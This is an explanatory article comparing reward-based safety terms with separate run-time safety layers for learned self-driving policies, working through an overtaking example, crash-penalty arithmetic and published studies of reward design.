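# Safety in a learned driving policy: reward terms or a separate safety layer

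## What are the two ways to make a learned driver safe?

A self-driving car needs software that turns sensor data into actions such as braking, changing lanes or pulling out into traffic. Engineers traditionally wrote that software as a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Many now train a large part of it instead. The trained part is a *driving policy*, a function (in practice a neural network) that takes in the current traffic situation and outputs either an action or a short planned path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys about a decade of such systems, from networks that mapped a camera image directly to a steering angle to current ones that produce whole trajectories.

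A neural network has no line of code that prevents collisions, so developers have to make a learned driver safe in some other way. The two obvious options are to penalize the policy during training whenever it crashes or takes a risk, or to add a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks dangerous ones before they reach the brakes and steering.

### How a policy learns to drive

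The most common training method is *imitation learning*. Developers record what human drivers did in many situations and adjust the network until its output roughly matches. The match is never exact, partly because people are inconsistent. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) points out that even one driver will act differently in the same situation on different days, and that the small remaining errors can accumulate into large ones. For example, the car might drift a little towards the verge. Careful humans rarely drive there, so the recordings hold few examples of how to get back, and the car's next action is worse than the last. Plain imitation also doesn't treat a crash as worse than a clumsy lane change, because it measures only how far the network's output is from what the human did.

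*Reinforcement learning* supplies such a scale. It is less common in driving than imitation, and developers often use it on top of imitation. At each step the policy receives a *state*, which describes the car's surroundings, such as the lane geometry, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the colour of the lights. The policy then picks an *action*. The simulator moves the traffic forward by a fraction of a second and returns a new state and a *reward*, a single score for the step. The *reward function* is the rule that computes this score. The reward does not identify the right action, so the policy has to find it by trial and error. Nearly all of this happens in simulation because the errors include crashes.

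A single step matters less than the whole drive, so training works on the total:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.99 and the policy acts ten times a second, a reward ten seconds away is 100 steps off and counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full value. If γ is 1, all rewards count in full, however distant.

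Even with the same policy in the same state, the car can meet a courteous driver or a careless one, so R varies from drive to drive. Training therefore adjusts the network to raise the *expected* total reward, E[R], which is the average of R over all the ways a drive could go, weighted by probability.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope eventually to run them in a real car. They used *self-play*, in which copies of the policy drive the moving vehicles in the simulated traffic and learn from one another. A vehicle scores 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches on its route, plus very small amounts for keeping to its lane, pointing the right way and moving at 2.5 m/s or more. It loses points for harsh acceleration, for crossing a red light and for hitting the edge of the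 road or another vehicle. The penalty for hitting either is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1.

Penalties of this kind are the *safety terms* of a reward function. During training, Sisask and colleagues drew C at random for each vehicle, so some drivers put avoiding collisions above all else and others gave it little weight. For testing, they set C to its maximum, where a collision at 20 m/s subtracts 3 points, as much as twelve waypoints add. In training, a collision also ended the run for any vehicle with C at 0.5 or above, so the vehicle lost any reward it might have collected afterwards.

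The Tartu policies choose one of 13 steering angles and one of 7 accelerations every tenth of a second. Other policies output a trajectory, which is a list of points for the car to pass through, and a conventional controller works out the steering, throttle and brake commands needed to follow it. These final commands are called the *actuation*. Guan and colleagues observe that trajectories have become the dominant output in research, partly because other software can check a planned path for collisions or for leaving the road before the car follows it. A steering command on its own is much harder to check.

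### The two designs as data flows

In what can be called the reward-only design, safety acts during training and then drops out of the picture:

- Training: state → policy → action → simulator → reward, including safety terms → adjustment of the policy
- On the road: sensors → policy → controller → actuation

The reward function runs only on the training computers. The car carries just the network trained with that function and executes whatever the network outputs.

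The safety-layer design adds a component to the second line:

- On the road: sensors → policy → proposed action → safety layer → controller → actuation

The literature has many names for this component, among them safety filter, shield, checker and run-time assurance. "Safety layer" will do for all of them. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides it into a monitor that measures how risky the proposed action is, a fallback that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes over. In its simplest form the rule is a switch. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

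u = u_nom if u_nom is admissible, and u = u_safe otherwise,

where u_nom is the proposed action, u_safe is the fallback and u is what the car actually executes. Each occasion on which the two differ is an *intervention*. Monitors range from simple distance thresholds to calculations of everywhere that other vehicles could go. The layer runs at every decision for as long as the car drives, and it needs no access to the inside of the policy.

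### A car behind a lorry

We can compare the designs using one example, in which a car must use the oncoming lane to pass a slow lorry on a two-lane road. The lorry does 60 km/h and the car can do 90, so at full speed the car gains a little over 8 metres on the lorry each second. It must gain about 60 metres to get from a safe distance behind to a safe distance in front, which takes roughly seven seconds even if it is already at full speed when it pulls out. An oncoming car, also at 90 km/h, is 300 metres away. The two cars would meet after six seconds, when the overtaking car still needs to gain about 10 metres.

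Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a driving policy that learns to overtake using a deliberately simple score. A drive without an accident scores between −1 and 1, high for a smooth pass and low for staying stuck behind. A drive with an accident scores −r, where r is a large number the designer has to choose.

Under the reward-only design, the policy has pulled out into gaps like this one many times in simulation. Each attempt that ended in a crash scored −r and made the network a little less likely to pull out in similar conditions. If training went well, the policy never proposes this pass. If it didn't, perhaps because the oncoming drivers in the simulator always braked, the policy proposes the pass on a real road and the car carries it out, because no later component checks it.

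A safety layer blocks the same bad proposal. It projects both cars forward, finds that they would meet while one is still on the wrong side of the road, and orders the car to stay in lane behind the lorry. The policy itself has not changed, so it may well propose the same thing a tenth of a second later, and the layer will block it again. The layer has to block the proposal before the car pulls out. Its usual *fallback manoeuvre*, the action that engineers have checked in advance and that the layer can always order, is a controlled stop, and stopping halfway past a lorry would leave the car standing in the oncoming lane.

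A developer can use both by putting a safety layer over a policy that has learned from penalties, or can combine the two more closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the driver into a learned part and a planner that involves no learning. The learned part chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and for each nearby vehicle whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The planner then looks for the path that best fits those Desires, subject to hard constraints. The path may not leave the roadway or come close to where another vehicle will be at about the same moment. They showed the scheme on a double merge, where streams of traffic from left and right cross into each other's lanes, and they call the result a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. Their planner looked only one second ahead, so it would not have caught the danger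 in the lorry overtake, where the cars meet after six seconds.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines the two designs in another way, for robots that compete with one another rather than road vehicles. The robot trains with the same safety layer it will use later, so it learns which of its proposed actions the layer will override.

### An older idea: Simplex

The practice of guarding a complicated controller with a simple one is older than learned driving. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described Simplex, an arrangement they had developed so that factories and defence systems could install new control software while running, even if that software contained errors. They demonstrated it with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction.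 Audience members could rewrite the controller during the demonstration and insert any bug. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the rule behind this. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. The guard only has to check whether the simple controller can recover from the state that follows, not whether the command is a good one. Sha's example from service is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

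A learned driving policy fits the role of the complicated controller because nobody can fully verify it. But traffic is harder to handle than a pendulum, because whether a car can recover depends partly on what other drivers do next.

### What the two sides disagree about

The case for leaving safety to training rests on scale. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in a system called Gigaflow. They used no human examples, yet they report the best results so far on three driving benchmarks and an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. On this view, safety and skill are the same thing. A policy trained on the consequences of enough bad overtakes will hang back from the lorry to get a better view, long before a checker would have anything to veto. Guan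 and colleagues favour run-time checks but concede that a shield that acts only on the finished plan may prevent a collision without improving the reasoning that led to it.

The opposing view is that safety should not be traded against progress at all. A penalty still allows that trade. In the Tartu score, a collision at 20 m/s loses the car the equivalent of twelve waypoints plus whatever it would have earned later. A designer can raise the penalty, but enough progress will always outweigh it, and because crashes are rare, they may barely change the average that training maximises. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard constraints belong "outside" the learning. Every action then has to meet the condition of avoiding a collision.

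The Tartu results offer some support for both approaches. Sisask and colleagues followed the Gigaflow recipe with networks about a tenth of the size. On test routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, the better of their two policies hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's did. That supports relying on training, but the result did not carry over to Waymax, a second simulator whose test scenarios come from recorded real traffic. There the same policy had a collision rate of 2.20%, against 0.43% for Gigaflow's. Three of its 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA happened while it was using the oncoming lane to pass someone. The team also inspected 110 of its red-light violations and found that in about 16% the car had swung into the oncoming lane to go round the stop line, because the penalty applied only to crossing the line itself. More training with the same reward would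 not obviously fix this, since the reward does not penalise the manoeuvre. Sisask and colleagues propose two remedies, both within training: longer training with larger networks, and more explicit guidance on the traffic code through extra reward terms or human examples.

Self-play raises a further doubt. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that policies which practise only against copies of themselves can settle on conventions that work among the copies but are alien to people. Their remedy is to add 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the training. The Tartu policy showed a similar problem in a situation close to the lorry example. It pulled out to pass while another vehicle was coming the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road. A safety layer might have blocked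 that pass, but it would not have taught the policy how to get out of the standoff.

How much experience a policy needs also depends on what the simulator leaves out. Sisask and colleagues acknowledge that their policies learned with perfect knowledge of every nearby vehicle's position, which no real car has. On a real road, a lorry hides much of the road ahead from the policy, and also from a safety layer that relies on the same sensors.

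## Why can safety terms in the reward make a driver both too cautious and unsafe?

The reward for a driving policy has to express several aims in one number. Designers usually add the aims up with weights:

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × discomfort − w₃ × collision

The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) is typical. At each step, the car earns points for the distance it gains along the lane and for its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, and it loses points for straying from the lane centre. At the end of the drive, it gains points for finishing the route or loses points for crashing or leaving the road. *CORAL* (2026) adds comfort terms, which subtract points for sudden changes in steering or throttle and for using throttle and brake together. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties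 for jerk (a sudden change in acceleration), following too closely and being a short time away from a collision. It also lists a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a car would earn even while parked.

### Every weighted sum puts a price on a crash

Adding the terms together sets how much progress makes up for a crash, even if the designer doesn't think of it that way. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a car gains 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If we ignore the terms for speed and progress, a car that arrives on 30% of its trips and hits another vehicle on the other 70% averages 0.3 × 25 − 0.7 × 10 = 0.5 points a trip. The reward by itself therefore favours this car over one that never sets off, which scores 0. The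 paper is about controlling rare risks, so the designers may not rely on this reward alone.

A crash usually also makes the car lose any later reward, as in the Tartu training. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which also reduces the progress points for risky driving, replaces the score for a whole 3.2-second stretch with −5 if a collision happens anywhere in it, and counts no later reward.

The relative weight of the crash penalty can also change during training. *CORAL* multiplies its 100-point bonus for reaching the goal by two factors, one that grows with the length of the route and one that grows with the stage of training. By its formula, a route of length 25 at stage 0 earns 100 points, and a route of length 100 at stage 3 would earn 880. The crash term has no such factor, so the crash penalty becomes smaller relative to the goal bonus as the routes get longer.

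### Three drivers behind a lorry

The overtaking example shows what different prices do. Suppose a completed overtake earns 1 point, staying behind the lorry earns nothing and a crash costs r points. Suppose also that training could produce any of these policies:

| Policy | Overtakes completed | Crashes | Expected score per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 − 0.0001r |
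| Cautious | 80% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.80 − 0.000001r |
| Stay-behind | none | none | 0 |

The bold and cautious policies score the same when 0.19 = 0.000099r, which gives r ≈ 1,900. With a smaller penalty, training that works perfectly will produce the bold driver. For example, a penalty of 1,000 is a thousand times the reward for an overtake, but the bold policy scores 0.89 and the cautious one 0.80. The cautious policy's score falls to zero at r = 800,000, and with any higher penalty the best policy is never to overtake.

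Counting overtakes and crashes gives the same thresholds. Over a million opportunities, switching from bold to cautious gives up 190,000 overtakes and avoids 99 crashes, or about one crash for every 1,900 overtakes given up. Giving up the remaining 800,000 overtakes avoids only one more crash.

Any r between 1,900 and 800,000 selects the cautious driver, but the policy doesn't start out as any of these drivers. Early in training it might complete half its overtakes and crash in one out of twenty, for an expected score of 0.5 − 0.05r, which is worse than staying behind for any r above 10. If the designer has chosen r = 10,000, the policy averages about −500 per opportunity at this stage, and the quickest way for training to raise the score is to stop the car from pulling out. A car that never pulls out never gathers the experience that would turn it into the cautious driver. It is *over-conservative*,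 which means it gives up progress without a matching gain in safety, since with more practice it could have completed most of the overtakes at almost no risk.

*DriveMind* (2025) reports this outcome for some of the older rewards it uses as baselines. A reward with only a collision penalty produced policies that barely moved, which is optimal under that reward because a parked car already gets the highest possible score. Another reward encouraged smooth forward driving but penalised collisions heavily, and the resulting driving was comfortable but "often overly conservative". *DriveMind* attributes this to the size of the safety penalties, and switching to a different training algorithm did not fully fix it.

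### The 2016 argument about rare accidents

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that the difficulty remains even with a well-chosen r. Their overtaking score is −r for an accident and between −1 and 1 otherwise, so accidents with probability p lower the expected score by pr. When pr is negligible, the learner may score higher by accepting the accidents and completing more overtakes. They conclude that r must be much larger than 1/p to keep the probability of an accident at or below p. They want p to be around 10⁻⁹, so r must be far above a billion.

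The 1/p rule covers the worst case, in which a whole overtake is at stake. In general, the penalty needed to reject the bolder driver is the difference in progress divided by the difference in crash probability. In the table above, 1/p for the bold driver is 10,000, but a penalty of 1,900 is enough because the cautious driver gives up only 0.19 of a point. If the penalty r is much larger than 1/p, a policy that crashes with probability p loses more to crashes than its overtakes can earn. With r = 10¹⁰, even a policy that completes every pass in which it doesn't crash would score worse than one that stays behind, unless its crash probability were below about 2 in 10 billion. A penalty large enough to guarantee the safety target therefore also makes overtaking score worse than staying behind for a driver that just meets the target.

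Their main objection concerns *variance*, which measures how widely the score scatters around its average. Lemma 3 in their paper puts a lower bound on it:

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr², for r ≥ 1/p

The proof is short. Variance is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average of R², and the average of R can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). For p = 10⁻⁹ the bound gives:

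| Penalty r | Expected loss pr | Variance, at least about | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1 | 10⁹ | 32,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 10¹¹ | 316,000 |
| 10¹¹ | 100 | 10¹³ | 3.2 million |

Without accidents, the variance would be at most 1, and 100 drives would be enough to estimate a policy's average score to within about 0.1. With r = 10¹⁰, the same precision requires 10¹³ drives.

Training requires estimating which way to adjust the network as well as the average score. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a *policy gradient*, in which the trainer runs a batch of drives and makes the actions in each drive more or less likely in proportion to that drive's total score. At p = 10⁻⁹, a batch of a million drives has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an accident. Almost every batch therefore contains no information about accidents, and in the rare batch with an accident, its score of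 −10¹⁰ far outweighs the other 999,999. That score also counts against every action in the drive, including the harmless ones, and a drive in their merging example has about 250 actions.

A standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the normal score, before making the adjustment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as unstable because it comes from the same scattered scores. They add that an accident with probability p occurs on average once in 1/p drives, so any method that learns by sampling drives needs at least that many. They therefore use a planner with hard constraints.

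### What better sampling can fix

The lemma holds when situations occur as often in training as on the road, but a simulator can make rare ones more frequent. Suppose that every accident involves an oncoming car hidden by the crest of a hill. This situation arises in one overtake in a million, and the policy crashes in one in a thousand such cases, so p is again 10⁻⁹. If the trainer starts drives in that situation, a crash occurs about every thousand drives instead of every billion. The trainer then multiplies the results by one in a million, the situation's real frequency, to keep the average correct. For r = 10¹⁰, this reduces the accidents' contribution to the variance by a factor of a million, from 10¹¹ to 10⁵. Measuring the average score to within 0.1 now takes about ten million drives, which a fast simulator can supply.

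This only works for dangers that somebody has thought of. A crash that begins in an unlisted situation still occurs at its natural rate. The trainer also needs to know how common each listed situation is, because a tenfold error in the frequency of hidden cars changes the weight given to that crash tenfold. Without the correction, the policy learns to drive in a world where hills routinely hide oncoming cars, and it will hang back behind lorries on roads where it could safely pass.

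A large volume of training also helps, because it gives the policy more incidents to learn from. Sisask and colleagues cite Gigaflow's result of more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road in a long self-play test. At that rate, its 1.6 billion kilometres of training would contain roughly 500 incidents, while a policy a hundred times safer would have about five over the same distance.

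Penalising near misses lets the policy learn without waiting for crashes. If one overtake in a thousand finishes with too little time to spare, a 100-point penalty for it adds only about 0.001 × 100² = 10 to the variance. But a near miss is a proxy for a crash. The penalty does nothing about crashes that come without a near miss, as when a car speeds out of a hidden side road, and it also penalises tight manoeuvres that are safe, such as edging past a parked van.

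The variance argument is strong when a policy learns from a bare crash penalty in ordinary traffic, but much weaker when it trains in a well-designed simulator. It does not rule out reaching very low crash rates through training. The trade-off between crashes and overtakes is harder to avoid, because a weighted sum would still exchange one for the other at the rate the designer had set, even if a trainer could measure every expected score exactly.

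### Why hesitation doesn't make the car safe

A heavy crash penalty can make a driver slow without preventing crashes, because the penalty acts only through crashes that happen in training. If the oncoming drivers in the simulator always brake in time, a reckless pass never ends in a crash there, and raising r from a thousand to a million does not discourage it. The same policy can then be timid at junctions, where its simulated crashes happened, and reckless on a two-lane road.

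An overly cautious policy also gets less training experience in the situations it avoids. Many training methods rely on a *value function*, a separate learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. The estimate is good in states the car has often visited and close to guesswork elsewhere. A policy that almost never overtakes has rarely been halfway past a lorry. If the lorry speeds up and leaves the car there, both the policy's choice of action and the value estimates that shaped that choice are based on very little data.

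Abandoning the pass at that point can be worse than completing it. In the lorry example, the complete pass takes about seven seconds. A car that gives up after four seconds has gained about 33 metres on the lorry. If it slows to 40 km/h to get back in behind, it loses only 5.6 metres a second relative to the lorry and needs another six seconds to return to its old position. It has then spent ten seconds in the oncoming lane, not counting the time it takes to brake.

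The Tartu policies were both too hesitant and unsafe. Even with the collision penalty at its maximum, the cars became stuck in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. Some stopped in the middle of a tight turn although they had room to complete it. Sisask and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that such turns were too unlike anything on the Tartu map. That would fit the explanation that estimates are poor in unfamiliar states. The better policy also had 15 collisions with other vehicles. Five were side-swipes, and in two the car failed to give way at a four-way stop.

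In three of the 15, another vehicle ran into the car from behind. A rear-end crash doesn't prove that the car in front was too cautious, and these happened in simulation, where software also controlled the following vehicle. But following drivers have to predict what the car ahead will do, and a car that brakes for no visible reason is hard to predict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a 2015 news report by Keith Naughton, "Human drivers are bumping into driverless cars and exposing a key flaw", and take such reports as a sign of how simplistic the driving policies of test vehicles were at the time. A collision penalty covers being hit from behind only if the simulated traffic includes drivers who follow too closely or react late. Without such drivers, training doesn't penalize the policy for the rear-end risk that stopping creates.

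### The prices that designers actually set

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten in detail, largely by writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. The latest of these papers date from 2020, so the results describe the field's early work rather than current practice. The review applies eight checks. Failing any of the first five in this table indicates a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

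| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of for outcomes? | 13 of 19 did |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | 9 of 9 did |
| Does it contain a loophole? | No catastrophic ones; one racing policy kept to the middle of the track because the reward paid for it |
| Does it leave out something important? | 10 of 10 did |
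| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No tally |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Does the paper leave the learning problem partly undefined? | 9 of 10 did |

To check how a reward ranks outcomes, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assume that anyone would prefer the parked car. The appendix to the 2021 preprint of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* calculates both scores under the reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017. Each metre of progress added 1 point, while total damage to the car subtracted only 0.00002 points. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway therefore scored 501, staying parked scored 0, and finishing scored 1,003. The reward still favoured finishing for a policy that could do so, but it gave a bad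 driver no incentive to stay parked.

The risk check asks how often a car can crash before driving scores no better than staying parked. If q is the share of drives that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

score(parked) = q × score(success) + (1 − q) × score(crash)

One reward for crossing a junction gave −0.01 per step, −10 for a crash and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues put the total scores at −1 for waiting until time ran out, 0.8 for a successful crossing and −10.1 for a crash. Crossing and waiting therefore score equally at q = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. For a 20-metre crossing, that is one crash every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine rewards, from a system called LeTS-Drive, broke even at one crash every 1.02 km. (The preprint lists LeTS-Drive's crash score as −515.71, which appears to be an error, since the result requires about −2,342.)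 The other seven rewards have no break-even point, because they score even a certain crash above staying parked.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. A car could crash 2,000 times as often and still be acceptable under the strictest reward. This estimate is rough because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, and the scores depend on assumed speeds and route lengths. The calculation also counts all future rewards in full, although nearly all the papers discounted them in training, and one of the seven rewards that favoured the crash came from a racing game. But none of these corrections is likely to close a 2,000-fold gap.

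There was a practical reason for such low collision penalties. As in the lorry example, a realistic penalty can teach a policy that crashes often to stop moving. Knox and colleagues accept this and suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The growing goal bonus in *CORAL* has the opposite effect, making collisions count for less relative to reaching the goal.

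The penalties probably look so arbitrary because the designers set them by trial and error, adjusting the weights until the policy drove well in their tests. As Knox and colleagues point out, nobody knows what weights chosen this way will do elsewhere, or after longer training. Missing terms matter too. The Tartu reward deliberately had no penalty for passing a stop sign, because the map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In most of them the car had nobody to give way to, but 14% created a dangerous situation.

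Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money as one principled way to set the weights. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If overtaking the lorry saves one person 30 seconds and an hour is worth $20, the overtake is worth about 17 cents, and one death costs as much as 70 million overtakes. If its crashes were fatal, even the cautious driver, with one crash in a million, should stay behind the lorry. To justify pulling out, it would have to crash less than about once in 90 million opportunities.

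### Charging for risk before the crash

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the reward by making the safety term respond to danger earlier. They begin with a failure taken from Knox and colleagues, in which a stationary obstacle blocks the road and the car loses points at every step for making no progress. A human driver would wait, but the policy may learn to drive into the obstacle because the accumulated penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for crashing.

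The discount factor determines how long a car can wait before it loses more points than it would in a crash. If the car loses c points per step while waiting and r points for a crash, and all rewards count in full, waiting becomes worse than crashing after r/c steps, however large r is. With a discount factor γ, a car that waits forever loses only c/(1 − γ) points. In the reward that Abouelazm and colleagues settled on, a stationary car loses 0.125 points per step for being below its desired speed, and a car that collides at crawling pace loses 25. Without discounting, the two penalties are equal after 200 steps. With γ = 0.99, a car that waits forever loses at most 12.5 points, which is less than the collision penalty, so it stays where it is.

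Their reward ranks its terms by level, with a weight of 1 each for progress and risk, 0.25 for driving style (speed and lane position), and 0.0625 for comfort. Breaking a traffic rule subtracts a further point. A collision ends the drive and subtracts between 25 and 50 points, depending on speed, and leaving the road subtracts 50. Running out of time subtracts nothing, so that the policy isn't penalized for waiting at a junction.

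The new part is the risk term, which surrounds each nearby vehicle with a zone that the car pays to enter:

penalty = [((|dₓ| − cₓ)/rₓ)^Pₓ + ((|d_y| − c_y)/r_y)^P_y + 1]^(−4)

Here dₓ and d_y are the distances to the other vehicle lengthwise and sideways, cₓ and c_y are the distances at which the two would touch, and rₓ and r_y are the extra clearances the designers want. The exponents Pₓ and P_y control how sharply the penalty falls off in each direction. The penalty is 1 at the point of contact and falls to 1/16 when the car is directly behind another vehicle with exactly the desired clearance. It soon becomes negligible beyond that.

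The reward applies this formula twice. One version uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The other calculates the clearance from how far each vehicle would travel before stopping, pessimistically assuming that the car ahead brakes hard while the policy's car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. When both vehicles are travelling at 5 m/s, this clearance is about 6 metres. For vehicles on crossing paths, the second version instead uses the time left before a collision, and the penalty starts at seven seconds.

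Abouelazm and colleagues trained policies in CARLA at seven junctions without traffic lights and tested them at three others. They compared the full reward with versions that had the same crash penalty but no risk term. The table shows the change when they added the risk term to the more developed version, which already had terms for progress, driving style and comfort. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a fraction of the maximum.

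| Traffic density | Collisions | Off-road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The abstract gives the average improvement as 21%, which matches the drop in percentage points. In relative terms, collisions fell by about 42%. Timid driving does not explain the gain, because average speed rose slightly in light traffic and fell by less than 5% in the heaviest, and no drive with the full reward ran out of time. This is good evidence that a driver learns more from early penalties for risk than from penalties for crashes alone, at least at this scale of training. The resulting driver is still far from safe, with a collision in at least one drive in five.

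The car also leaves the road far more often. In the heaviest traffic, the increase in road departures offset more than half of the reduction in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the drive. The final penalties don't explain the change, because the penalty for leaving the road is at least as large as for any collision. The risk term is a likelier cause. It penalizes the car at every step spent close to other vehicles, and the car can avoid this penalty by steering away from them, even off the road.

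## Can a better training objective remove the problem?

Abouelazm and colleagues kept the weighted sum and improved one of its terms. Other researchers have changed the objective more thoroughly. Some have worked out how large the crash penalty has to be, some give no progress points for unsafe driving, some replace the crash penalty with a limit on risk, and some score a policy by its worst drives instead of its average one. A large enough penalty would solve the problem if every action had a predictable result. In traffic, none of these changes guarantees a safe driver, because the policy has to act before it knows what others will do, and because training only approximates the best policy.

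### How large the penalty has to be

In the lorry example, any crash penalty above 800,000 made staying behind the best choice, because even the cautious driver crashed now and then. If the car could predict exactly where each action leads, a cautious driver would never crash, so raising the penalty would not make overtaking less attractive.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate the penalty for this predictable case. The engineer lists the states that count as violations, such as a collision. Other states are not violations but lead to one whatever the car does, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. Thomas and colleagues call these *irrecoverable* and assume that the violation follows within H steps. After a violation, the car loses C points at every step forever. The best policy then always chooses safe actions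 if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step. The proof compares two totals. An unsafe action earns at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever, while a safe action can earn at least r_min forever. The formula makes the first total smaller than the second.

For example, suppose the ordinary reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy takes ten steps a second, and a crash can become unavoidable up to five seconds ahead, so H is 50. With γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.65, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 65 points at the moment of the crash. With γ = 0.9, the equivalent single penalty is about 1,930 points, although a lifetime of perfect driving is worth only 10. Heavier discounting gives a crash five seconds away so little weight that only a huge penalty outweighs the progress before it.

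Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar theorem and add that any penalty above the threshold gives the best of all the safe policies. The required penalty can grow exponentially with the time between the point of no return and the failure. They therefore advise penalizing the earlier of two states that both lead to failure. In the lorry example, that would mean penalizing the car when it is alongside the lorry with no gap to return to, a few seconds before the crash.

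The theorem requires bounded rewards, a bounded time to failure and actions with predictable results. Driving in traffic does not meet the last condition. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to hold for uncertain systems if "safe" is redefined as safe against every possible disturbance. On a public road there may be no state that is safe in this sense, since another driver can always swerve into the car. For systems without such states, they recommend limiting the risk and expect a failure penalty to make the policy worse.

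Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their argument to random outcomes. They call an action unacceptable if even the best driving afterwards leads to a violation with probability p or more, and assume that the violation then comes within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty includes a division by qγ^H − p, which must be positive for the argument to work. They also note that q cannot exceed p, so qγ^H − p is never positive and no penalty meets the condition as written. Fixing the algebra would still leave a difficulty, because two actions just either side of the threshold p crash almost equally often, and the penalty needed to separate them grows without limit as the difference shrinks.

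Even in a predictable world, the theorem describes the best policy, and a trained network falls short of that. The true value of a state drops sharply at the point of no return, because travelling one metre further can make a crash unavoidable. A network fits a fairly smooth function to the examples it has seen, so a very large penalty also lowers its estimates for safe states near that point, and the car avoids those too. A smaller penalty may leave some states beyond that point looking acceptable. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not hold for neural networks and leave open whether any finite penalty is enough.

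Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments on simulated walking and running robots, where a violation usually meant falling over. When they raised C, the robots fell less often but learned more slowly. Their method caused far fewer violations than the other safe-learning methods they tried, with similar or better rewards, but it did not eliminate them. Their algorithm recalculates C from the rewards seen so far, and *ROSARL* (2023) likewise estimates the penalty during training. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the penalty, but the network is still an approximation.

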